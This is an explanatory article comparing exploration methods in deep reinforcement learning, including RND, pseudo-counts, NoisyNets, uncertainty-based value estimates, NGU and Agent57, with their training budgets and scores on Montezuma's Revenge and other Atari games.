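Suppose the target turns a new screen into the numbers 0.4 and −0.2, while the predictor gives 0.1 and 0.2. The bonus is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. After many visits, the predictor might give 0.35 and −0.15, and the bonus would be only 0.005. The target's numbers are meaningless in themselves but useful because the predictor matches them well only on screens similar to those it has trained on.

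Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of examples of another digit. The predictor's error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples rose. Ordinary training did not teach the predictor to copy the target on every possible image, which is possible in principle and would make the bonus vanish everywhere. Because the target always gives the same output for the same screen, RND also avoids much of the trouble that chance events cause when an agent predicts the future.

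The randomized priors that Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed in the same year also rely mainly on a fixed random network. Burda and colleagues show that RND's error can be interpreted as the disagreement within an ensemble that uses these priors, when every member has learned to predict zero. Unlike the ensemble, RND's predictor never receives the game's rewards, so its bonus measures uncertainty without taking the task into account.

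RND can still guide an agent over long distances, because the agent learns a value function for future bonuses as well as for future points. For this reason, *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) treats RND as a simple form of optimistic value learning.

### Why the novelty return continues after death

Burda and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly and uses a value function to judge how well its actions turned out. They gave the network two value outputs, one for future points ($V_E$) and one for future novelty ($V_I$), and added them:

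$$V = V_E + V_I$$

Separate estimates allow points and novelty to be treated differently. The return for points ends when the game is over. Otherwise, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

The return for novelty continues into the next game. If it ended at death, an agent that failed a dangerous jump that might lead to an unseen room would lose all the novelty it could still have found, so it might learn never to try. Because the return continues, the agent loses only the time it takes to get back through familiar rooms, where the bonus is small.

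The two returns also have different discount factors, 0.999 for points and 0.99 for novelty. A reward 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value at 0.999 but less than 1% at 0.99. This matters in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a skilled player. Using 0.999 for points greatly improved the score, but using it for novelty as well lowered it.

Letting the novelty return continue after game over increased the number of rooms the agent found but barely changed its average score. Using two value outputs did not help when both returns ended at game over.

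### What RND scored, and with how much training

The table compares the original results on Montezuma's Revenge. The RND agents played with sticky actions. Some of their results come from *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, OpenAI's blog post about the same experiments. "Copies" are games the agent plays in parallel.

| Agent | Frames | Runs | Average score | Rooms found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
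| DQN with pseudo-counts (2016) | 50 million | 5 | 2,461 | 15 |
| DQN with pseudo-counts (2016) | 100 million | 5 | 3,439 | not reported |
| RND, 32 copies (2018) | 1.6 billion | 10 | 7,570 | all 24 in one run |
| RND, 128 copies (2018) | 1.97 billion | 3 | 8,152 | not reported |
| RND, 1,024 copies (2018) | about 16 billion | 9 | 10,070 | 20 to 22 |

The average human score in these comparisons is 4,753. The highest score in any single RND game was 17,500, reached when one of the ten agents with 32 copies completed the first level.

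Ali Taïga and colleagues point out that RND was trained for much longer than pseudo-counts. RND's main result, 8,152, took 1.97 billion frames, or roughly a year of continuous play. That is about 20 times the 100 million frames used for pseudo-counts. RND's higher average of 10,070 took about 160 times as many frames as pseudo-counts, or more than eight years of play. The two methods also used different learning algorithms, so their scores cannot show which bonus is better.

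PPO without a bonus is a fairer baseline for measuring RND's contribution. It averaged 2,497, and RND more than tripled that score. Still, three runs are few for a game in which an early choice, such as going left or right from the first room, can determine much of the score. When Burda and colleagues repeated one of their settings with ten new runs, the results differed greatly from the original ones, and they thought such choices were the likely reason.

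Another bonus rewarded errors in predicting the next screen, with the rest of the agent kept the same. This agent averaged only 400 points because it kept moving back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions made it impossible to predict exactly when it would cross the boundary.

RND's benefit was uneven on the other five games. It raised the score from 105 to 8,666 on Private Eye and from 0 to 1,859 on Venture. Scores on Gravitar, Solaris and Pitfall were close to those of plain PPO, and neither agent found any positive reward on Pitfall. The improvement on Venture depends on the base agent, since Rainbow scored well there with only epsilon-greedy exploration.

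More parallel copies helped partly because the bonus is temporary. The agent must learn to reach a new room while the room still earns a bonus, and more copies give it more experience in that time. Burda and colleagues kept the predictor's training batches the same size so that the bonus would not fade faster as they added copies.

OpenAI reports that small details of the code also made the difference between an agent that never left the first room and one that could complete the level. One bug made the return for points continue after the agent died.

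RND did not solve the hardest part of the level. The level has four keys and six locked doors, each key opens one door, and the final room is behind two doors. To finish, the agent has to save two keys for those doors instead of using them on nearer doors that give points immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, so the agent completed the level only rarely and by accident. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles local exploration, such as finding out what an object does, but not plans that coordinate decisions over long periods.

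The agent also kept looking for novelty after it had collected all the points it could reliably get. It often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. The researchers suggest that these situations remained novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent had rarely experienced them.

RND is still in use, and *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies it to language models. Newer bonuses can work in fewer steps. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards improvement in prediction instead of prediction error, and its agent reached meaningful scores on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while the comparison methods took more than 40 million.

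### Playing without the score

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with RND's bonus alone. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms. In the best setting, one of five runs found 21 rooms, and four of the five reached a best score of 6,700. The agents were not rewarded for points, but they scored some by collecting the keys they needed to open doors to new rooms. Their scores were not consistently high, because collecting the same objects again soon stopped earning a bonus.

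Super Mario Bros. suits this kind of training even better, since moving through a level keeps revealing new scenery. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the game using ICM's bonus alone, and it got through more than 30% of the first level. It also learned to dodge and kill enemies without any reward for doing so. It could not get past a pit that required a precise sequence of 15 to 20 button presses, so it never received a bonus for what lay beyond.

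An agent can also lose what it has learned when the bonus runs out. When Pathak and colleagues moved the trained agent to the third level, it covered an average distance of 319 with no further training. After more training there on curiosity alone, it covered only 98. Once it reached an obstacle it could not pass, the bonus fell almost to zero and its behaviour gradually got worse.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) extended this kind of training to 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. With much longer training and 2,048 parallel copies, a curious agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Besides the score, the researchers withheld the signal that marks the end of an episode, because in some games an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive. The agents mostly avoided death anyway, since it returned them to the familiar start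 of the game.

Curious agents using ICM's kind of summary scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and those using summaries from a fixed random network did so in 70%. Random play is a low standard, and curious agents did worse than it on a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey. The researchers suggest that curiosity often works in games because designers reward players with new things to see as they make progress. In Breakout, each brick the ball destroys earns points and creates a new pattern.

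Seeking novelty sometimes raised the score by accident. In Bowling, the curious agent outscored agents trained on a simplified version of the score. OpenAI attributes this to the scoreboard's hard-to-predict flashing after a strike. In Pong, where a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent, the curious agent tried to prolong the game instead of winning it.

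## How large is the gap on the same games?

The scores given so far do not show how large the gap between the two kinds of exploration is, because the agents also differed in learning algorithm, training time and test settings. A fairer comparison changes only the exploration method. Three studies come close to this. Two found that novelty bonuses did far better on Montezuma's Revenge, and the third got mixed results there. On most other games, bonuses helped little or not at all. None of the three tested an ensemble with randomized priors, the method that handled long chains.

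### Bootstrapped DQN on 49 games

In 2016, Osband and colleagues compared bootstrapped DQN with double DQN on 49 Atari games. Bootstrapped DQN follows one of ten value heads for a whole episode. Double DQN is a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating values. Both agents trained for 200 million frames.

On Montezuma's Revenge, double DQN never found a reward. Bootstrapped DQN found the first key after 20 million frames, but its best average score in any test period was 100, the value of that key. The researchers thought prioritized replay might help. This method trains an agent more often on stored experiences that it predicted badly, so the agent can learn more from a rare success.

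Results on other sparse-reward games were mixed. Bootstrapped DQN outscored double DQN on Private Eye, 1,813 to 158, but scored lower on Gravitar, 286 to 709. The two agents were close on Freeway and Venture. Across all 49 games, bootstrapped DQN's best score was higher than double DQN's on 24, lower on 24 and the same on one.

Bootstrapped DQN's benefit was mainly speed. It reached the human tester's level about 30% sooner on average. Over the first 20 million frames of 14 games, a fast-learning version collected a normalised total of 0.62, compared with 0.35 for double DQN. This version sometimes settled early on a poor policy, so the researchers used a slower one for their main results. Every agent's total on Montezuma's Revenge was zero. Osband and colleagues point out that many Atari games have small rewards along the route to a high score, which may be why dithering does so well on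 them.

Osband and colleagues returned to Montezuma's Revenge in 2018 with randomized priors and a stronger version of DQN with prioritized replay. They tried several scales for the random networks' outputs, averaged three runs for each, and published learning curves but no table of scores. They concluded that the prior can be "absolutely critical" to exploring this game. But they compared the agent only with a DQN baseline, so the experiment does not measure the gap between randomized priors and a novelty bonus.

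### Estimating uncertainty with one network

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, avoided the ensemble by having a single network estimate both the value of each action and how uncertain that value is. Ordinary value learning relies on the Bellman equation, which makes an action's value equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The researchers proved that a similar equation gives an upper bound on the uncertainty:

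$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s',a'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a' \mid s')\,u(s',a')$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is the bound on the variance of the action's estimated value. The local uncertainty, $\nu(s,a)$, covers what the agent doesn't know about the action's immediate results. The sum averages $u$ over the possible next states and actions, weighted by their probabilities $P$ and $\pi$. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². An action that leads into a familiar corridor can therefore have a high $u$ if the corridor ends in an unexplored room.

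In a small environment, $\nu$ shrinks in proportion to one over the number of tries. For Atari, the researchers needed a substitute for that count. The last hidden layer of the network turns each screen into a list of numbers, $\phi(s)$, from which the agent computes

$$\nu(s,a) = \phi(s)^\top\, \Sigma_a\, \phi(s)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_a$ summarises the screens on which the agent has already taken action $a$. The result is small when the current screen resembles those, and it is exactly one over the number of tries if every screen has a separate entry in the list. Resemblance depends on features that the network learned in order to predict points. These features may reflect the position of a small ball but not a change in the background.

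The agent then picks the action with the highest value after adding noise:

$$a = \arg\max_b \Big( Q(s,b) + \beta\, \zeta_b \sqrt{u(s,b)} \Big)$$

where each $\zeta_b$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. Suppose β is 1 and one action has an estimated value of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A second action with an estimate of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.2 wins about 40% of the time. A third, with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, would beat the first only about three times in ten million. The third action is ten times as uncertain as the first, but the agent hardly ever tries it because it is very unlikely to be better.

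One weakness is that the agent draws new noise at every step, so nothing keeps it on one route. Bootstrapped DQN lost its advantage on long chains when it switched heads at every step. The proof also assumes that the policy is fixed and that the agent never revisits a state within an episode. These assumptions don't hold in Atari games, and O'Donoghue and colleagues call their Atari agent a heuristic.

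On Montezuma's Revenge, the basic one-step form consistently scored about 500 after 200 million frames, which corresponds to picking up the first key and moving into the second room. The n-step form, which passes uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time, reached about 3,000 after 500 million frames. That was then close to the best published results, but for that run the researchers raised β from 0.01 to 0.016 specifically for this game. With the standard setting and 200 million frames, the n-step form scored less than 1% of the human tester's result.

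### The same uncertainty as a novelty bonus

O'Donoghue and colleagues also built a novelty-driven agent for comparison. It used the same DQN and the same local uncertainty as a measure of unfamiliarity. Their other agent used this uncertainty to vary its value estimates, while the novelty-driven agent added the square root of the uncertainty to the reward as a bonus and explored with epsilon-greedy.

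A small example shows why this could matter. The agent chooses between a short route with one uncertain reward and a long route with $H$ smaller uncertain rewards. The total for each route is equally uncertain, with variance $\sigma^2/n$ after $n$ tries. The uncertainty Bellman equation adds up variances along the long route, while a bonus adds up standard deviations:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sigma^2}{Hn} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{Hn}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{H}{n}}$$

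The first sum is correct. The second is too large by a factor of $\sqrt H$, or about 3.2 for a route of ten steps. The agent must take the long route ten times as often as the short one before the two bonuses are equal. O'Donoghue and colleagues simulated this with a short route worth 1 on average and a long route worth 0. Over 500 runs, the agent using the uncertainty equation quickly settled on the short route, while the agent using the bonus took much longer.

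The Atari comparison covered 57 games, with 200 million frames and three runs per game. The n-step form had the best score on 32 games, the one-step form on 14, the bonus on seven and plain DQN on one, with three ties. The median human-normalised scores were 126% for the n-step form, 95% for the one-step form, 77% for the bonus and 79% for plain DQN.

The n-step form had the extra advantage of passing its uncertainty back faster. The one-step form is a fairer match for the bonus, and it still scored higher on 39 games and lower on 17, with one tie. But neither form did so well on the seven sparse-reward games:

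| Game (human-normalised score, %) | DQN | With bonus | One-step uncertainty | n-step uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 81 | 122 | 0.02 | 126 |
| Gravitar | 2.4 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | −0.5 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Pitfall | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Private Eye | −0.04 | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0.33 |
| Solaris | 3.5 | 8.2 | 18.6 | −6.5 |
| Venture | 4.1 | 10.8 | −1.2 | 8.7 |

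Each form beat the bonus on two of these games, lost on four and tied on Pitfall. Most of the differences are a few percentage points and come from only three runs, so they are weak evidence. The exception is Freeway, where the one-step form failed almost completely. The overall advantage of using uncertainty to vary value estimates therefore came from games where reward is more frequent. This makes sense if the method depends on features learned from reward, because sparse reward provides little to learn them from.

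The one-step form's lead on Montezuma's Revenge shows that a novelty bonus isn't always the better choice, even on that game. But the bonus it beat was weak. The agent with that bonus reached about 4% of the human score, while the 2016 pseudo-count agent averaged 3,439, or about 72%, after half as many frames. The pseudo-count agent also had a better learning target, which is why O'Donoghue and colleagues built their own baseline instead of comparing the published scores.

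### Several methods on one Rainbow agent

Ali Taïga and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of exploration methods on these games. They added several novelty bonuses, one at a time, to the same Rainbow agent and trained each version for 200 million frames with sticky actions, averaging five runs per game. They left out other changes that earlier work had made alongside the bonuses, such as the modified learning target used with pseudo-counts.

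They also included NoisyNets, which explores by adding random noise to the weights of the network. An ordinary layer computes $Ws + b$ from its input $s$. A noisy layer computes

$$y = (W + W_{\text{noisy}} \odot \varepsilon^W)\,s + (b + b_{\text{noisy}} \odot \varepsilon^b)$$

where the ε terms are random numbers and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Training adjusts $W_{\text{noisy}}$ and $b_{\text{noisy}}$, so the agent learns how much noise to use. Each draw of the noise gives a different value function, which makes NoisyNets the closest thing in this study to randomized value functions.

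| Game (average score at 200 million frames) | Epsilon-greedy | NoisyNets | ICM | Pseudo-counts | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,442 | 1,246 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 2,435 | 2,796 | 5,028 | 5,199 |
| Pitfall | −5 | −16 | −36 | −7 | −2 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 4,340 | 26,364 | 5,277 | 19,422 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 3,025 | 1,470 | 1,623 | 1,684 |
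| Venture | 1,592 | 1,646 | 1,556 | 1,356 | 1,555 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and pseudo-counts scored about twice as high as NoisyNets and more than six times as high as epsilon-greedy. A second version of pseudo-counts that used a neural network as its density model scored 4,652. RND was hardly better than the older version of pseudo-counts, so its much higher score in 2018 probably came more from longer training and a different agent than from a better bonus.

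The scores at earlier points in training show what kind of gap this was:

| Method (score on Montezuma's Revenge) | 10 million frames | 50 million | 100 million | 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.5 | 553 | 780 | 780 |
| NoisyNets | 13 | 2,493 | 2,486 | 2,435 |
| ICM | 0 | 1,161 | 2,450 | 2,796 |
| Pseudo-counts | 232 | 2,550 | 5,119 | 5,028 |
| RND | 1.5 | 2,790 | 5,189 | 5,199 |

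At 50 million frames, NoisyNets scored almost as high as pseudo-counts and RND. Its score did not rise over the next 150 million frames, while theirs doubled in the first 50 million of those. NoisyNets therefore settled at a lower score rather than just learning more slowly. Epsilon-greedy also stopped improving, at an even lower score.

The test slightly favoured the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge. Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned each bonus for its final score on that game, trying at least five strengths for each, but kept the original settings for NoisyNets. Nobody knows how much NoisyNets would have gained from tuning.

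The bonuses had no consistent advantage on the other six games. Epsilon-greedy scored about 39% more than the next-best method on Gravitar, and NoisyNets did best on Solaris. No method earned a positive average score on Pitfall. The scores on Private Eye differ widely, but they also changed a lot during training. The second version of pseudo-counts, for instance, scored 26,765 at 100 million frames and 12,211 at 200 million.

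Private Eye also shows how misleading a short run can be. Rainbow with epsilon-greedy scored 128 points after 50 million frames but 26,039 after 200 million, about 37% of the human score. The later score supports the researchers' view that a stronger agent can make up for simple exploration. At 50 million frames, that view had looked too optimistic for this game.

They suggest that prioritized replay, which is part of Rainbow, may provide some of the same benefit as a bonus. A bonus encourages the agent to repeat a rare experience so that it can learn from it. Prioritized replay lets the agent learn from the stored experience many times without repeating it.

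### Sixty games and a billion frames

Ali Taïga and colleagues then ran the same methods on 60 Atari games. The gains from novelty bonuses came mostly on Montezuma's Revenge. Elsewhere, the bonuses raised scores on a few games and lowered them on others by about as much. They did not improve scores on hard games at the expense of easy ones, a trade-off one might expect from an agent that spends more effort exploring.

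After 200 million frames, RND had a higher score than epsilon-greedy on 25 games and a lower one on 34, with one tie. NoisyNets scored higher than epsilon-greedy on 44 games and higher than RND on 45. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but some are not:

- RND scored 2,675 on Chopper Command, compared with 12,578 for epsilon-greedy.
- Pseudo-counts scored 0 on Elevator Action, where epsilon-greedy scored 75,946.
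- ICM scored 32 on Enduro, compared with 2,153 for epsilon-greedy, after having reached 1,683 earlier in training.
- Pseudo-counts raised the score on Seaquest from 16,045 to 27,028.

Tuning the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge might have made them too strong for easier games. To check, the researchers retuned pseudo-counts and RND on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Breakout. Scores improved on those five games, and both bonuses still did much better than epsilon-greedy on Montezuma's Revenge. But they did no better on easy games outside the five, so the choice of tuning game does not explain the pattern.

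The researchers also extended training to a billion frames on the sparse-reward games and several easier ones. Scores on the easier games kept rising with every method. On the sparse-reward games, only RND on Montezuma's Revenge benefited, while most other scores levelled off or fell. The researchers had tuned the bonuses for 200 million frames and expected tuning for a billion to improve the results.

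### Random goals

Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared RND and NoisyNets with a method of their own. Random Latent Exploration, or RLE, gives the agent a new random goal at the start of each episode, and also during long ones. The goal is a list of random numbers, $z$, which determines an extra reward for every state:

$$r = r^{\text{ext}} + \lambda\, \phi(s') \cdot z$$

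Here $\phi(s')$ is a list of features of the new state, and λ sets the size of the extra reward. The agent's networks receive $z$ as an input, so its actions can depend on which states currently give extra reward. It may head for a different room when the goal changes.

RLE fits neither kind of exploration exactly. Like an agent with randomized value functions, it follows one random preference for many steps. But its goals always come from the same distribution, so they do not narrow as the agent learns about the task. They do not favour unfamiliar states either.

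Mahankali and colleagues added each method to PPO and tested it on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game. They used only 40 million frames for every game except Montezuma's Revenge. RLE had the best overall score and was more likely than not to beat each of the other methods on a randomly chosen game. RND and NoisyNets each had less than an even chance of beating plain PPO.

The order was very different on Montezuma's Revenge. RND scored 4,407, plain PPO 2,077, RLE 79 and NoisyNets 0. The length of these runs is uncertain because the paper gives it as 200 million frames in one place and 400 million steps in another. RLE did much worse than PPO alone, so its random goals seem to have interfered with learning. One possible reason is that RLE keeps no record of where the agent has been, so nothing directs the agent from familiar rooms to new ones.

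On Venture, RND was again ahead, with 969 points compared with 783 for RLE, 401 for PPO and almost none for NoisyNets. On Freeway, RND scored lowest, with 21, while RLE and NoisyNets both scored about 32. All four scored under 100 on Private Eye, which is not surprising after only 40 million frames, since Rainbow needed much longer to make progress there.

The researchers also tested the methods in a simple maze of four connected rooms on a 50 by 50 grid. The only reward was 1 point in the corner opposite the start. After 2.5 million steps, RLE and NoisyNets averaged 0.6, while RND and PPO averaged 0. The advantage of a novelty bonus on Montezuma's Revenge therefore does not extend to every sparse-reward problem.

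### NoisyNets as a stand-in for randomized value functions

Both Ali Taïga and colleagues and Mahankali and colleagues found a large gap between RND and NoisyNets on Montezuma's Revenge. How relevant this gap is to task-value exploration depends on whether NoisyNets is a good example of it. Mahankali and colleagues chose NoisyNets to represent a group of methods that includes bootstrapped DQN because it had done well in earlier comparisons. *More Efficient Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Sampling* (Ishfaq, Tan and colleagues, 2024) also describes NoisyNets as a neural-network version of RLSVI.

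But Osband and colleagues had already found in 2018 that NoisyNets, even after extensive tuning, failed on longer versions of the chain problem that their ensemble with priors could solve. They trace this to how the agent learns its uncertainty. Suppose one state always leads to another, with no reward in between. If the agent is unsure what the second state is worth, it should be equally unsure about the first. NoisyNets instead learns by reducing the squared difference between the two estimates, while treating their noise as independent. The average error is then smallest when the first state's estimate equals the average estimate for the second and has no noise. Uncertainty about a distant room therefore never reaches the start of the route, so the agent has no reason to head there.

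NoisyNets also lacks a separate prior to keep the agent exploring when every reward so far has been zero, so it lacks both features that made randomized value functions work on long chains. Its results also depend heavily on the base agent. On Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 2,435 with Rainbow and zero with PPO. It raised scores on most of the 60 games with Rainbow, but did not improve scores overall with PPO.

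The twofold gap in the Rainbow test is thus an estimate for a weak form of randomized value function. An ensemble with priors might narrow the gap, since it can plan a long detour to reach an uncertain room. But it might do no better, because success on the chain, which has only a few thousand states and two actions, doesn't guarantee success with a game's screens. To find out, researchers would have to add such an ensemble to the test by Ali Taïga and colleagues, with the same Rainbow agent and as much tuning as the bonuses received.

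Ishfaq and colleagues offer another candidate for such a test. Their method draws a value function by adding noise to the training of a single network. In its simplest form, called Langevin Monte Carlo, each training step changes the weights $w$ as follows:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \tau \nabla L(w_k) + \sqrt{2\tau/\beta}\;\xi_k$$

The second term is an ordinary step of size τ towards a better fit to the data, where $L$ measures the error. The last term adds normally distributed noise, $\xi_k$, which is smaller when β is larger. The noise keeps the weights moving among values that fit the data reasonably well, so stopping after a number of steps gives approximately a random draw from those values. The researchers also add a term that favours value functions with a high value at the start of the episode, which makes the agent more optimistic.

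This gives the agent a new value function for each episode without training an ensemble. Ishfaq and colleagues report that it significantly outperformed other strong methods on tasks that need deep exploration, and matched or outperformed them on several difficult Atari games. These results make it a more convincing example of task-value exploration than NoisyNets, but results on selected games cannot replace a comparison across the whole set with the same base agent.

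## How much of Agent57's success came from curiosity?

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first learning agent to outscore the human tester on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It used a novelty bonus to encourage curiosity, but the bonus was decisive on only three games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye. A closely related agent with no bonus beat the tester on the other 54.

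### A novelty bonus that renews itself

Agent57 grew out of an earlier agent, Never Give Up (NGU). *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) addresses a weakness of earlier novelty bonuses, which fade as a place becomes familiar. If a corridor leads to several unexplored rooms and its bonus has faded, the agent has little reason to go back through it and may never find the rooms. NGU therefore combines two measures of novelty, one for the current episode and one for the whole of training.

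For the episodic measure, the agent stores a summary of every screen it sees and empties this memory when the episode ends. The summaries come from an encoder like ICM's, which leaves out much of what the agent cannot affect. The agent compares each new summary, $f(x)$, with the ten most similar ones in its memory:

$$r^{\text{episodic}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i K\big(f(x), f_i\big)} + c}$$

The similarity $K$ is 1 for identical summaries and close to 0 for very different ones, so the sum acts as a pseudo-count for the current episode. The small constant $c$ keeps the bonus finite. If the similarities add up to 4, the bonus is about 0.5.

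The lifelong measure is RND's prediction error, rescaled to a number α that equals 1 when the error is average. It multiplies the episodic bonus:

$$r^{\text{int}} = r^{\text{episodic}} \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha, 1\},\, 5\}$$

If α is 3, the bonus of 0.5 becomes 1.5. After many episodes, α falls to 1 or below and the bonus returns to 0.5, but visits in earlier episodes never reduce it below that. NGU's bonus is therefore a clear example of unbounded curiosity, because the agent can earn it again in every episode, even in a game it knows thoroughly.

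Badia and colleagues first tested the episodic bonus in random mazes whose walls changed colour at every step. An agent with this bonus learned to follow each branch to its end and then backtrack. Agents that used RND or an untrained encoder learned only to avoid the walls, since the changing colours made every screen look new.

### Episodic against lifelong novelty

On Atari, Badia and colleagues added the bonuses to R2D2, a descendant of DQN. R2D2 learns from 256 games in parallel and has a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. Each agent in the table trained for 35 billion frames, and the scores are averages of three runs.

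| Bonus | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,300 | −3.5 | 32,500 |
| Lifelong only | 10,400 | −0.5 | 19,500 |
| Episodic only | 3,000 | 7,700 | 40,500 |
| Both (NGU) | 10,400 | 8,400 | 100,000 |

Lifelong novelty mattered most on Montezuma's Revenge, and episodic novelty mattered most on Pitfall. NGU was the first agent to earn a positive average score on Pitfall without human demonstrations or hand-made features. It crossed 14 rooms before its first reward and visited an average of 46 per episode. Lifelong novelty had only a weak effect on Pitfall. One explanation Badia and colleagues suggest is that many of the game's rooms look alike, so discovering another one earns little novelty bonus.

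The gap on Private Eye is smaller than it looks, because almost all of the score beyond 40,000 points comes from two rewards of about 30,000 each.

### Thirty-two policies with different weights on novelty

An agent with a permanent bonus would always be partly distracted from its task. NGU avoids this by learning 32 policies with one network, which takes the policy's number as an input. Policy $j$ weights the novelty bonus by $\beta_j$, which ranges from 0 to 0.3. The policy with a weight of 0 pursues only points, and NGU's reported scores are from this policy. It benefits from the policies that seek novelty because they share its network. The intermediate policies also matter. With only the two extreme policies, NGU scored below zero on Pitfall.

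Badia and colleagues also compared the policy that gave no weight to novelty with the one that gave it the most. The first scored higher on 45 of the 57 games and the second on 11, with one tie. On Boxing, the first scored 99.7 and the second 3.8. Curiosity had been necessary for learning Pitfall, but the first policy still scored higher there, with 7,800 to the second's 1,300.

Montezuma's Revenge was an exception. The policy with the most weight on curiosity averaged 16,800 there, compared with 10,400 for the policy rewarded only for points. To score above 16,000, an agent has to reach the second level, which requires saving two keys, something RND agents had rarely done.

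An experiment with hand-made features shows how episodic novelty could solve the problem. Badia and colleagues gave a single-policy version of NGU the character's position, the room, the level and the number of keys, and cleared its memory only after every third episode. Repeating an earlier choice of doors now earned less novelty reward, so the agent used its keys differently in each of the three episodes. It averaged 14,660 points in the first and 34,040 in the third. With learned features, the agent did not vary its choices this way, probably because those features barely captured the number of keys.

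### What Agent57 changed

NGU beat the human tester on 51 games, one fewer than R2D2, which had no novelty bonus. One of NGU's failures was Surround, where the player tries to trap an opponent's snake. Trapping it earns a point but sends the player back to the start, while wandering keeps producing new positions. A single network had trouble learning values for both scoring points and finding new positions.

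Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, therefore used one network for extrinsic value and another for novelty:

$$Q_j(s,a) = Q^{\text{ext}}_j(s,a) + \beta_j\, Q^{\text{int}}_j(s,a)$$

The Agent57 paper tested separate networks for points and novelty in an empty room with one coin, where picking up the coin earned 1 point and ended the episode. The best way to collect novelty was to avoid the coin and visit every other square. As the novelty bonus grew, NGU's points-only policy failed to fetch the coin more often, but separate networks made it much more reliable. On Surround, separating the networks raised NGU's score from −9.3 to 9.8, close to the maximum of 10.

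Two other changes helped the agent connect actions with much later results. The network trained on sequences of 160 steps instead of 80, and the highest discount factor rose from 0.997 to 0.9999. A reward 5,000 steps away keeps about 61% of its value at 0.9999 but less than a millionth at 0.997.

The last change was a meta-controller, which chooses one of the 32 policies at the start of each episode. NGU had given every policy about the same amount of play, even if it contributed little.

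### How the controller chooses

The controller treats each policy as a lever whose payout is the undiscounted extrinsic return of the episode, in other words the game score. Novelty does not count. For half of the training episodes, the controller picks a policy at random. For the other half, it picks

$$j = \arg\max_j \left( \bar R_j + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_j}} \right)$$

where $\bar R_j$ is policy $j$'s average score within the last 160 episodes, and $n_j$ is how many of those episodes used it. The second term favours policies that the agent has rarely used lately.

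Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two policies, one curious and one that pursues only points. At first, neither has scored. The curious policy has played 90 of the last 160 episodes and the points-only policy has played 70, so the controller compares 0.11 for the curious policy with 0.12 for the points-only policy and picks the latter. It keeps balancing the two this way until one scores. Then the curious policy reaches a few keys and averages 40 points, while the other still averages 0, so the controller favors the curious one. Much later, the points-only policy has learned the route and averages 2,600, while the curious policy keeps leaving it and averages 1,900. The controller now favors the points-only policy, even if the curious one is still finding new rooms.

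Even then, random choices keep some curiosity in training. Half of Agent57's policies have a novelty weight above 0.15, so at least a quarter of its training episodes use one of them, regardless of which policy the controller rates highest. A separate process records the scores by playing the policy with the best recent average, so Agent57 can drop novelty from its final play.

### What the agents scored

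The table compares the agents on the three hardest exploration games and on Skiing. The R2D2 and NGU scores come from the 2020 NGU experiments. MuZero is a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model of the game. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) gives the training lengths for MuZero and Agent57.

| Agent | Frames | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Private Eye | Skiing |
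|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | – | 4,753 | 6,464 | 69,571 | −4,337 |
| R2D2 | 35 billion | 2,300 | −3.5 | 32,500 | −11,082 |
| NGU | 35 billion | 10,400 | 8,400 | 100,000 | −22,978 |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 0 | 0 | 15,300 | −29,968 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 9,352 | 18,756 | 79,716 | −4,203 |

Agent57 trained for 90 billion frames, which is about 47 years of continuous play and 450 times the usual budget. It passed the human tester on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but the last game, Skiing, took 78 billion. It beat the tester there by only 134 points, much less than its scores varied between runs. NGU and Agent57 both played without sticky actions.

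Agent57's achievement was to keep most of NGU's success on hard-exploration games without failing on the other games. It did not beat NGU on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

### Separating novelty from credit assignment

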